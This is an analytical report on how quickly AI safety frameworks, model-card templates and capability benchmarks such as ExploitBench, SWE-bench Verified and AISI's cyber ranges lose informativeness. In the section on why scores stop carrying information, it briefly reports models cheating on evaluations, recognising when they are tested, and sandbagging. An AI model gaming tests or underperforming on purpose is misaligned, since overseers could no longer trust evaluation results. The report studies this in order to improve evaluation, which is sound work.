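A document's revision rate depends on its length. Suppose a standard has 100 independent items, each with a half-life of ten years, and its owner issues a new version whenever one fails. The document's hazard rate is 100 times that of a single item, so its half-life is about 37 days. A standard with ten equally durable items would have a half-life of a year. The longer standard would appear to decay ten times as fast, even though its items last just as long.

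A version number also doesn't show how much has changed. Anthropic amended one footnote in version 2.2 and rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, but each counts as one replacement in the 102-day figure. If the calculation tracked individual items instead of versions, the footnote change would count as one failure at most, and every part of the policy that survived the rewrite would stay in the sample.

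The largest item-level study comes from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which continuously reviewed a set of COVID-19 guidelines. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations from 26 guidelines between March 2020 and August 2022. They counted each update as the end of one recommendation and the start of another, and treated the 228 still unchanged at the end of the study as censored. The median lifetime was 739 days (about 24 months), compared with about 60 months in an earlier study of whole NICE guidelines. The comparison is loose because knowledge of COVID-19 changed unusually fast.

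Within the set, the median lifetime was 335 days for recommendations about drugs and 775 days for other kinds of treatment. Items that ended in a minor update, such as a clearer sentence or a new link, had a median of 100 days, because users often asked for such changes soon after publication. The median was 739 days for items that ended in a major update, which included withdrawals. The early minor updates resemble Anthropic's run of small revisions after version 3.0, and the gap between the two medians is a good reason to estimate separate rates for corrections and for changes of substance.

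NICE's records also come closer to showing when a recommendation stopped being valid. Its staff searched for new evidence every week and logged the date on which something called a recommendation into question. On average, they published the update or withdrew the recommendation 29 days later, so the revision date was a reasonable guide to when the recommendation had stopped being valid. AI developers could easily log the date on which each item in their frameworks is called into question.

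Items in the same document are not independent, however, so a calculation that treats them as independent will make the result look too precise. A quarter of the NICE recommendations ended between day 739 and day 781, which suggests that staff changed or withdrew many of them together. Dividing events by days in force would give a half-life of 448 days, far below the median of 739 days that McFarlane and colleagues read from the Kaplan-Meier curve. Baron and colleagues had the same problem with families of related technical standards, so they grouped each family before judging whether a difference was significant.

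A rate calculated by counting items still depends on what counts as a failure. The 2025 edition of the transparency index left nine of 100 indicators unchanged and adapted 36. Assuming a constant hazard over about two years, the half-life of an indicator is roughly 7 months if adaptation counts as failure and 21 months if it doesn't. Both figures measure how quickly indicators were revised rather than how quickly they became obsolete.

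### Calendar time and capability time

All these lifetimes are measured in days or years, but an AI disclosure item usually fails because systems have changed, and the pace of change varies. *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* (Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues, 2001) pointed out that a scheduled review can come too early in a slow field and too late in a fast one. *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* (Blind, 2007) found that faster technological change shortens the lifetimes of formal standards.

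One way to measure a standard's age is by how far the technology has moved since its last release. Baron and colleagues did this with a "technology gap", which counts the patents filed in the standard's field since that release and gives older patents less weight. Standards bodies were more likely to replace an older standard when the gap was large, but the gap made no difference for very new ones.

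For AI, decay could be measured against progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year.

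Measuring durability by the rise in the best index score, instead of in days, changes how some of Anthropic's versions compare. Version 1.0 lasted 392 days and version 2.2 lasted 286, but the best score rose by about 10 points under version 1.0 and about 9 under version 2.2. By this measure, the two versions were almost equally durable.

The half-life can also be expressed in points instead of days. Epoch AI's trend lines rise by about 43 points between September 2023 and December 2026, if one extends the later line past June, when its data end. Eight replacements in 43 points give a half-life of about 3.7 points, which is 96 days at 14 points a year and 225 days at 6 points a year. If revisions follow capability, a half-life in points, unlike one in days, would remain usable after the pace of progress changed.

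Anthropic's revision dates offer little support for that condition. The index trend rose by about 5 points during the four quick revisions of 2026 and by about 6 in the following months, when there were none. Capability growth was roughly steady across both periods, so it can't explain why the revisions clustered.

The index is also too imprecise to measure short lifetimes. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 each lasted about one point on the index, while the 90% confidence interval for a single model, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Because the index is built from benchmark scores, using it to time when those benchmarks saturate would be partly circular.

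A general index may be the wrong measure for some items. A cybersecurity threshold depends on hacking ability, and an item about human approval of an agent's actions depends on how companies deploy agents, which can change without any rise in test scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses narrower measures alongside the index, including a combined mathematics score and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. A researcher could match each item to the most relevant measure, but would then have several half-lives that are hard to combine.

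Developers also reach the same capability at different times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 on the index in March 2026, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July. A test that is informative only up to about 157 points would have stopped being useful for OpenAI's models in March and for Moonshot's in July.

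## Applying older model-card and evaluation templates to current systems

A back-test applies an older standard to a current system to find out which items still work and what the standard misses. Unlike a count of revisions, it can reveal an obsolete item that nobody has rewritten. It requires only the old template and a recent system card, both public, but the result depends heavily on choices the researcher makes before reading the card.

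### The procedure

The researcher first splits the template into items and records what each was for. The items are easy to miscount. Mamirov and colleagues say their scoring framework for AI documentation has 23 subsections, but their table lists 36. A percentage of items is hard to interpret unless the report includes the full list.

The researcher then chooses system cards by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the latest full card from each leading developer. Without such a rule, the researcher could easily pick the cards that make the template look worst.

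Next come the coding rules. Under the rules used here, a coder answers two questions about each item:

- Does the card answer it fully, partly or not at all?
- Would a full, truthful answer for a current system still help the reader the item was meant for?

The coder marks an item "obsolete" if even a full answer would not help. Otherwise, the coder marks it "informative", "partial" or "missing", depending on what the developer wrote. This way, an item isn't marked obsolete just because the developer didn't answer it. Coders also have to match answers to items by meaning, since headings are unreliable. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they reviewed, including 97 for usage information and eight for the license.

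Two coders should work separately and report how often they agreed before they settle their differences. The raw percentage flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each coder had assigned codes at random in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

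Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) preregistered their plan for *Evaluation Cards* and narrowed 748 candidate papers on AI evaluation to 52. Two reviewers independently coded 730 recommendations from those papers by features such as type and intent, and their agreement was high (kappa between 0.865 and 0.895). Agreement in a back-test would probably be lower, because judging whether an answer still helps someone is harder than this kind of sorting.

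*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found some subjective judgment unavoidable even with a detailed rubric. Two analysts scored most of the evaluations independently, all three authors met to resolve disagreements, and they then invited the companies to object. Such meetings probably improve the final scores, but readers can judge a rubric's clarity only from how closely the scorers agreed before meeting.

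The back-test measures retention and coverage. Retention is the share of the old template's items that still get an informative answer. Coverage is the share of the new card's material that fits anywhere in the old template.

### The 2019 model card against a 2026 system card

The following example applies Mitchell and colleagues' model card template to Anthropic's September 1, 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It is an illustration by a single coder, so there is no figure for agreement between coders. The coder relied mainly on the system card's summary, introduction and table of contents, and may have missed answers that appear only in the body of later chapters.

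The template has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues list prompts under most of them in a one-page summary, and the text of their paper adds five for Ethical Considerations. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) divides that section into the same five and proposes reorganizing it around trustworthiness and risk management. The template has 29 items if each prompt counts as one item and each section without prompts also counts as one.

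| Section | Informative | Partial | Missing | Obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer; date; version; further resources; contact | Training methods; license | Citation | Model type |
| Intended use | Intended users | Out-of-scope uses | | Intended uses |
| Factors | Factors evaluated | Relevant factors | | |
| Metrics | Performance measures | Uncertainty | | Decision thresholds |
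| Evaluation data | Datasets | Motivation; preprocessing | | |
| Training data | | | Training data | |
| Quantitative analyses | | Results by single factor | Results by combined factors | |
| Ethical considerations | Mitigations; risks and harms; especially risky uses | | | Sensitive data; bearing on human life |
| Caveats and recommendations | Caveats | | | |
| **Total (29)** | **13** | **8** | **3** | **5** |

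Most of the model details fields still apply. Anthropic gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 along with the date, so readers no longer have to infer how recent the training data is. The license field is only partly answered, because customers use Claude as an online service under a usage policy that sets out what they may do with it. The card lists the model type as "large language model", which doesn't distinguish Claude from its competitors.

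The 2019 example card for a smile detector listed specific intended uses, such as cartoon effects and descriptions for blind people, and ruled out detecting emotions. Fable 5.1 is "available for general use", and Anthropic could hardly describe its intended use much more narrowly and still be accurate. The item on intended users is still useful because Fable and Mythos are for different customers. For out-of-scope uses, Mitchell and colleagues had in mind technical limits, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", whereas Anthropic mostly describes what it forbids or blocks. A buyer therefore learns more about prohibited uses than about tasks the model does badly, although the card does mention that quality varies by language.

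The factors section has lasted surprisingly well because Mitchell and colleagues worded it generally enough to fit distinctions they could not have foreseen. In 2019, the factors were groups of people, equipment such as cameras, and surroundings such as lighting. For Claude, the safeguards and tools around the model matter at least as much. Anthropic labels its results as Fable or Mythos and tests prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and web browsing.

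Decision thresholds are harder to code. In the metrics section, a decision threshold is the score at which a classifier's output becomes a "yes", and the smile detector's card used 0.5. A model that writes text has no single cutoff, so the item is obsolete for it. But the filters around Fable do have cutoffs, and Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the cybersecurity filters, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. A coder who counts the filters as part of the system would mark the item "missing", because customers would like to know where that margin is set.

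Other early templates have similar mismatches. Dhar and colleagues note that FactSheets, another 2019 proposal, describe a whole AI service, so their questions about customer workflows and data retention may not apply to a model tested on its own. Datasheets describe datasets, and BenchmarkCards describe benchmarks. Anthropic's card covers one set of model weights in two configurations, so some of the 2019 template questions have two correct answers.

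The evaluation data section fits better. Anthropic names dozens of test sets, and an appendix gives the blocklist used for one of them, Humanity's Last Exam. The blocklist is a modern counterpart to image cropping, which Mitchell and colleagues gave as an example of preprocessing.

The card is weakest on training data and quantitative analyses, where the old items are still sound. Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might keep their data secret, but asked them to disclose at least the basic distribution of groups of people in the data, so that readers could anticipate biases. Anthropic's introduction has no such breakdown. The card includes tests of social bias and of performance in different languages, but its table of contents lists no results for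 combinations of groups, such as older women.

Two of the ethical questions on a model card no longer distinguish one model from another: whether the model uses sensitive data, and whether people could use it for decisions about health or safety. The answer to both is yes for a general-purpose model trained on the public web. Mitigations, harms and risky uses, by contrast, now take up much of the card.

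Retention is therefore 13 of 29 items, or 45%, and rises to 72% if partial answers count. Five items, or 17%, are obsolete. If Ethical Considerations counts as one informative item, as in Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the total falls to 25 items, retention to 44%, and the obsolete share to 12%.

A second coder would help show how reliable these figures are. If that coder used the four codes in the same proportions as the first and agreed on 23 of the 29 items, raw agreement would be 79%. Chance alone would produce 32% agreement, so kappa would be about 0.70.

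### How much of the new card fits

Coverage can be estimated from the page numbers in Anthropic's contents list, where the eight main chapters run from page 11 to page 205. The estimate depends on what counts as having a place in the template, so the table gives a strict and a loose count.

| Chapter | Pages | Specific 2019 prompt | Any 2019 heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | 3 | 3 |
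| Evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Agentic safety | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **195** | **49 (25%)** | **168 (86%)** |

The strict count includes only pages that answer a specific prompt, not pages that fit only under a catch-all such as "risks and harms". Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to choose metrics according to a model's intended use. The metrics in the capabilities chapter fit that criterion, but tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon don't, because they measure a use the developer is trying to prevent. The pages counted from the two middle chapters cover cybersecurity mitigations and bias.

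The loose count includes everything except model welfare, the possible interests of the model itself. Its weakness is that 119 of the 168 pages fit only under open-ended headings. The entire ethical section of the smile detector's card was two sentences about the use of celebrities' faces.

Mitchell and colleagues said their list wasn't exhaustive and invited developers to adapt it, so the strict count may be unfair to the format. For a regulator, though, the strict count is the better guide to what a standard obliges a developer to disclose, because a company could answer every 2019 prompt and leave out the entire alignment assessment. The loose count shows whether the format has room for that material.

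Page counts are also a crude guide to importance, and companies divide their cards differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has about one page on data and training and 28 on monitorability, meaning how well overseers can detect misbehavior, partly by reading the model's reasoning. Coverage for that card would look quite different. The structure can be more stable within one company. Mowshowitz's outline of Anthropic's next card, published in November, has the same numbering for the first five chapters. A proper back-test would need cards from several developers, but perhaps not every card from each.

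### Items the old template lacks

The retention figure is probably too high because the 2019 prompts are so broad. A developer can answer "what datasets were used" by naming them, which may leave out the most important detail.

Reed and colleagues found a clear example in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which a model has to identify every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. A coder using the 2019 template would still have marked the dataset item as answered.

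One comparison checks the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM, so the comparison shows what older reports lacked by a newer standard, the reverse of applying an older template to current systems. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 to compare.

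Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, full details of how testers elicited the model's best performance, or a statement of what result would have disproved the company's conclusion. The best-documented single evaluation in the Opus 4 report met only 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met only 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies with relatively detailed reports, so other companies probably disclosed less.

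Reuel and colleagues found similar gaps on a much larger scale. They combined public records covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, then checked whether each result included the settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of results. The output length limit was missing for 95.6%, and 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For tests of agents, nobody had recorded the evaluation plan or the limits placed on the run. The 2019 card has no specific entry for any of these settings.

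Some of this may come from how the team gathered the data. Its software draws on leaderboards and shared databases, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in a long PDF could count as missing. This could also affect the finding that, in 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported a result, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%. Still, the missing details seem to matter. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

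Reuel and colleagues' format also has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or superseded. This would be an easy way to warn readers about an outdated test, but the field was empty for every benchmark. It is new and voluntary, so developers may just not have had reason to fill it in.

Other recent proposals add items about the people behind an evaluation. Dhar and colleagues' form has a place for risk assessments by outsiders, and they recommend a clear route for challenging a developer's claims. When they filled in the form for two small open models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, they had to enter "N.A." under outside assessments for both. Audit Cards covers who carried out an evaluation and what access they had. Eval Factsheets is roughly a model card for evaluations. Reuel and colleagues class both as covering only part of what readers need, because neither includes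 records of individual test runs.

Mamirov and colleagues' framework suggests how far priorities have moved since 2019. It assigns 45 of its 100 points to critical risks and safety evaluations, and only three of those 45 are for fairness and bias, the main concern of the original model card. Across the 50 models they scored, documentation lost 148 of a possible 200 points on deceptive behavior, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. The team chose the weights, so they reflect what it considers important in 2025, not necessarily what every reader needs.

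Automated scoring would make frequent back-tests affordable. In one method, three language models read the public documents and vote on whether each subject is detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring all 50 models this way cost less than $3. But language models may share the same blind spots, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people working independently. A sensible compromise would be to have people code a sample and check the automated scores against it.

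### Separating the developers from the yardstick

A disclosure score can change because of a change in what developers disclose or in what researchers ask for. The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a natural experiment because its team kept the same indicators from one edition to the next, then rewrote most of them for the following edition.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 under the revised list. Because of the revision, the rise and the fall don't measure the same thing, so the lower 2025 score doesn't by itself show that openness declined.

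The fall can be split into two parts. Let s(d, k) be the average score for the disclosures of year d under the indicators of year k. Then:

s(2025, 2025) − s(2024, 2024) = [s(2025, 2024) − s(2024, 2024)] + [s(2025, 2025) − s(2025, 2024)]

The first bracket is the change in disclosure measured with the old indicators, and the second is the effect of changing the indicators. Both brackets depend on s(2025, 2024), a back-test that requires someone to score the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 list.

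Even without that score, the nine indicators that the team left unchanged can explain at most nine points of the 18-point fall, because each is worth one point. At least half of the fall must therefore have come from indicators that the team adapted or replaced. Stricter criteria don't necessarily account for all of those points, since companies may also have become more secretive about the same subjects, as AI21 Labs did about energy use. The set of companies also changed between the editions, so a fair comparison would include only those that appear in both.

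The earlier rise is easier to interpret, but it isn't a pure measure of openness either. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, whereas for the 2024 edition, as Mamirov and colleagues note, developers supplied the data directly. Part of the 21-point gain could therefore have come from companies answering questions that the researchers had previously answered for them. Even when the indicators stay fixed, changing how answers are collected can make scores harder to compare.

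### The problem of hindsight

Coders in 2026 know how AI developed, and this hindsight may bias their judgments of older items in either direction. They might lower retention by dismissing a reasonable 2019 question because chatbots have since replaced smile detectors as the main concern. They might also raise it by reading "evaluation factors" as a question about safeguards and crediting the template with too much foresight.

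The same items can be applied to systems from the template's own time. Doing this with Mitchell and colleagues' two example cards, on smiles and toxic comments, changes the interpretation of several results. Neither card includes a citation, a license or a contact address, so the missing citation in Anthropic's card isn't evidence that disclosure has declined. Secrecy about training data isn't new either. The toxicity card describes its data as proprietary, although it names comments from Wikipedia and *The New York Times* among the sources.

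The check also weakens the case for coding two of the five items as obsolete. Both example cards give the model type as "Convolutional Neural Net", so even in 2019 the item did not distinguish between them, though it could still have helped an engineer who was considering a different kind of model. Neither card addresses the question about human life, so the cards give no evidence that it ever worked. The smile detector's card does give useful answers to the other three items, on intended uses, decision thresholds and sensitive data.

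On this evidence, between three and five of the 29 items became obsolete in about seven and a half years. Assuming a constant hazard, that implies a half-life of roughly 28 to 48 years, though a single system card can't support a precise estimate. Most of the old items remain useful, but three quarters of the new card falls outside their specific prompts. Tracking only the survival of items would therefore overstate how well the 2019 template has aged.

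A researcher could further reduce hindsight bias by hiding the prompts' ages from coders. This would mean mixing the 2019 prompts with prompts from current templates, rewriting them all in the same style and removing the dates. It would work for "intended users" but not for "decision thresholds", which coders would recognize as old from its wording.

The best protection is for researchers to publicly register what counts as failure for each item in a current standard before the outcome is known. A separate pair of coders would then apply these rules to each new system card. Such a study can't recover the history of the 2019 template, and researchers would have to wait for its results, though the wait might be short because the leading developers publish new cards often.

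## How long safety tests remain informative

Required tests are especially prone to obsolescence, because the meaning of a score depends on which models exist.

### Why scores stop carrying information

The best-studied cause is saturation. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores bunch together well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new type of model may pull ahead again. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the gap that chance could produce:

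R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as a test gets longer. An index near 1 means the test can't separate the top five models, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

To stop very long tests from dominating the index, the researchers treat each test as if its length were the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 81% on a 500-question test and the fifth best scores 78%. The test is treated as having about 22 questions, and its index is 0.94, in the highest class. If all 500 questions count, the index falls to 0.25, which is low. Only 18.3% of the researchers' benchmarks stay in the same class under this change, although the ranking hardly changes. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring that one has expired.

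The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling. If five models all scored 10% on a very hard test, that test would get the maximum index value, even though a regulator could still use it to see what none of the models can do.

Test material can also leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for leaks in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. In one case, Google's model needed only the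 problem's ID.

Faulty tasks do little harm until models approach the highest achievable score. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail. If nobody could fairly solve those 82 problems, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84%. That limit hardly matters when comparing a model that scores 30% with one that scores 40%. But by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures could have come from faulty problems. The benchmark had these flaws from the start but was useful until models improved, so this is a case of obsolescence as well as bad drafting.

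Faults can also raise scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. Leaks may also raise scores. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

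Finally, models may recognize that they are being tested. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, describes models that increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn when they are being evaluated. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. A model might also perform below its ability, which would lower its capability scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies of benchmarks, cites research showing that developers can make models underperform this way, known as sandbagging. Unlike saturation, this problem may not be visible in the scores.

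### ExploitBench lasted 109 days

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, May 15, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name to measure how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Google had already fixed them all, and the model receives the fix along with the vulnerable code.

ExploitBench checks for 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses, whereas earlier tests often counted a crash as success. Automatic graders verify each capability using random values that change on every attempt, so a model can't pass by printing an expected answer.

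In May the benchmark separated models well. The eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code, but only GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution, and on only one flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws. Government testers quickly adopted the benchmark. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST on July 23, used it to compare a new Chinese model with others.

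Forty days later, on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. ExploitBench had set an upper limit on the best models' measured ability for 109 days, counting from the date of its paper. The true period was probably a little shorter, since OpenAI must have run the test before announcing the result.

OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 and reported a score of 39.0% on it. OpenAI didn't say how the original material might have reached the model, but Lee and Brumley had put their code and the public models' transcripts online, and the fixes were already public by then.

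Leaked answers may not explain all of the 61-point difference. The newer flaws may be harder, and the two scores may count partial success differently. With only 20 flaws in the set, chance in which ones were included could also move the score by about 20 points in either direction. Even at the top of that range, 59%, the score would be far from perfect, so the original result clearly overstated how reliably Astra could attack unfamiliar flaws.

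The original set also could not measure abilities above its ceiling. While attacking the newer set, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate work with experts, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI based its Critical rating on this broader evidence as well as the benchmark.

The replacement set will also become less informative, because its 20 flaws are now public and training data from after August may include them. A company can keep building new sets from recent disclosures, but scores on different sets won't be directly comparable.

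*ExploitGym* (2026), a larger test published the same month, has 898 tasks based on real flaws in several kinds of software. It reports that the best two models at launch, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced working attacks for 157 and 120 of the tasks, or about 17% and 13%. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 42.4% for Astra. ExploitGym could still measure improvement after ExploitBench no longer could, though size isn't the only difference between the two benchmarks.

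### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaner version of a 2023 benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 original problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on February 23, 2026, so the benchmark's useful life was about 18 months.

OpenAI announced its judgment on that end date, but the benchmark may have failed earlier. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI could not tell from the scores alone whether models had stopped improving or the remaining problems were faulty. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

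Scores rose faster on the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best result on the 731 public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark because of the broken tasks, but judging by the scores, it would probably soon have had little room left to measure improvement anyway. Careful preparation had not prevented either problem. Both benchmarks take their tasks from code that people wrote for one another, often after long discussions, and a task's written description may leave out something the tests require.

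### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step, rather than on isolated tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre. A newer version of Mythos later completed every range AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

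The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it, but AISI announced on December 1 that GPT-6 Astra had solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

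The Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them, so the range never set an upper limit for them. AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Models took eight months, from April to December, to go from solving a weakly defended network to solving a hardened one, but that is not how long either range remained informative.

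Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use Astra to break into a well-defended company. But readers can no longer use Zero Energy to argue that the model lacks the ability.

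AISI's trend estimates help explain why a harder test stays informative for so short a time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would slightly more than double during the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A new test with tasks eight times as long would allow for three doublings, which would take about 14 months at the newer rate, compared with 24 at the earlier one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, so 14 months may be optimistic.

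Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test based on serious unpublished flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, a set as large as OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench would cost $1 million to $2 million. It would lose much of its value once the flaws became public. Some outside testers also say they now get days with a new model instead of weeks.

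### What systematic studies add

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how long safety tests last on average, because they are well known partly for having failed, and they leave out tests that still work.

Akhtar and colleagues chose their sample of 60 benchmarks more carefully, drawing mainly on widely cited benchmarks and 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The benchmarks were 1 to 114 months old. The researchers observed each one only once, so they do not estimate how long benchmarks take to saturate.

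The study also examined what makes tests last. Larger test sets were less saturated, as expected if saturation partly reflects a lack of statistical precision. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age, though the researchers caution that the groups differed in age overall. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Privacy may still prevent leaks, even if it can't stop models from becoming good enough to answer every question.

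Other estimates are less precise. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." In the same article, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, claims that the company's agents surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells automated attack testing and gave its agents extra training, so its experience is a better guide to how fast a specialist can exhaust the available tests than to how long those tests last for general-purpose models.

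### What a score can rule out

Unlike ordinary product comparisons, safety tests often need to give regulators evidence that a model cannot do something. A low score provides that evidence only if any model able to cause the harm would also pass the test. For example, if writing a working browser attack requires the ability to trigger a known flaw, a model that can't trigger one can't write the attack. Passing the test shows that the model can overcome that one obstacle, but it doesn't rule out the ability to do harder things.

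Models pass the easy tests first, so over time only hard tests can still produce reassuringly low scores. But if a test requires more skill than causing the harm does, a model may fail it and still be dangerous.

Irregular, a company that tests models for the leading developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite in its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware. The Elite tier therefore remains informative about the limits of Astra's abilities, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could attack ordinary businesses, which might require only the skills tested in the lower tiers. Astra also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so designers' difficulty labels don't reliably predict which challenges a model will fail.

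Even a well-chosen hard test gives false assurance if the testers don't get the model's best performance. GPT-5.5 did not achieve full code execution on any flaw in Lee and Brumley's standard setup, but it did on one when run in OpenAI's own coding tool. A developer that reported only the first result would have ruled out a capability the model already had.

A standard that specifies a test will usually become obsolete sooner than one that specifies what the test should determine. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, depends on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, and doesn't specify a benchmark. When scores on ExploitBench reached 100%, OpenAI could still assess that ability with newer flaws and expert testing. If a rule had required an ExploitBench score, developers could have kept complying indefinitely, but within four months the score would have stopped giving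 regulators an upper limit on a model's ability.

If a standard specifies only the question, the developer decides what counts as evidence. It may choose a test that its model fails for irrelevant reasons, or one that competitors don't use. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in the 61 reports they reviewed, so developers already have many to choose from. A standard could limit this choice by setting conditions for an adequate test. It might require that the best current model score well below the test's maximum, and that the developer explain why a model capable of the harm would pass. These conditions would apply even as tests changed, and outsiders could check whether they were met.

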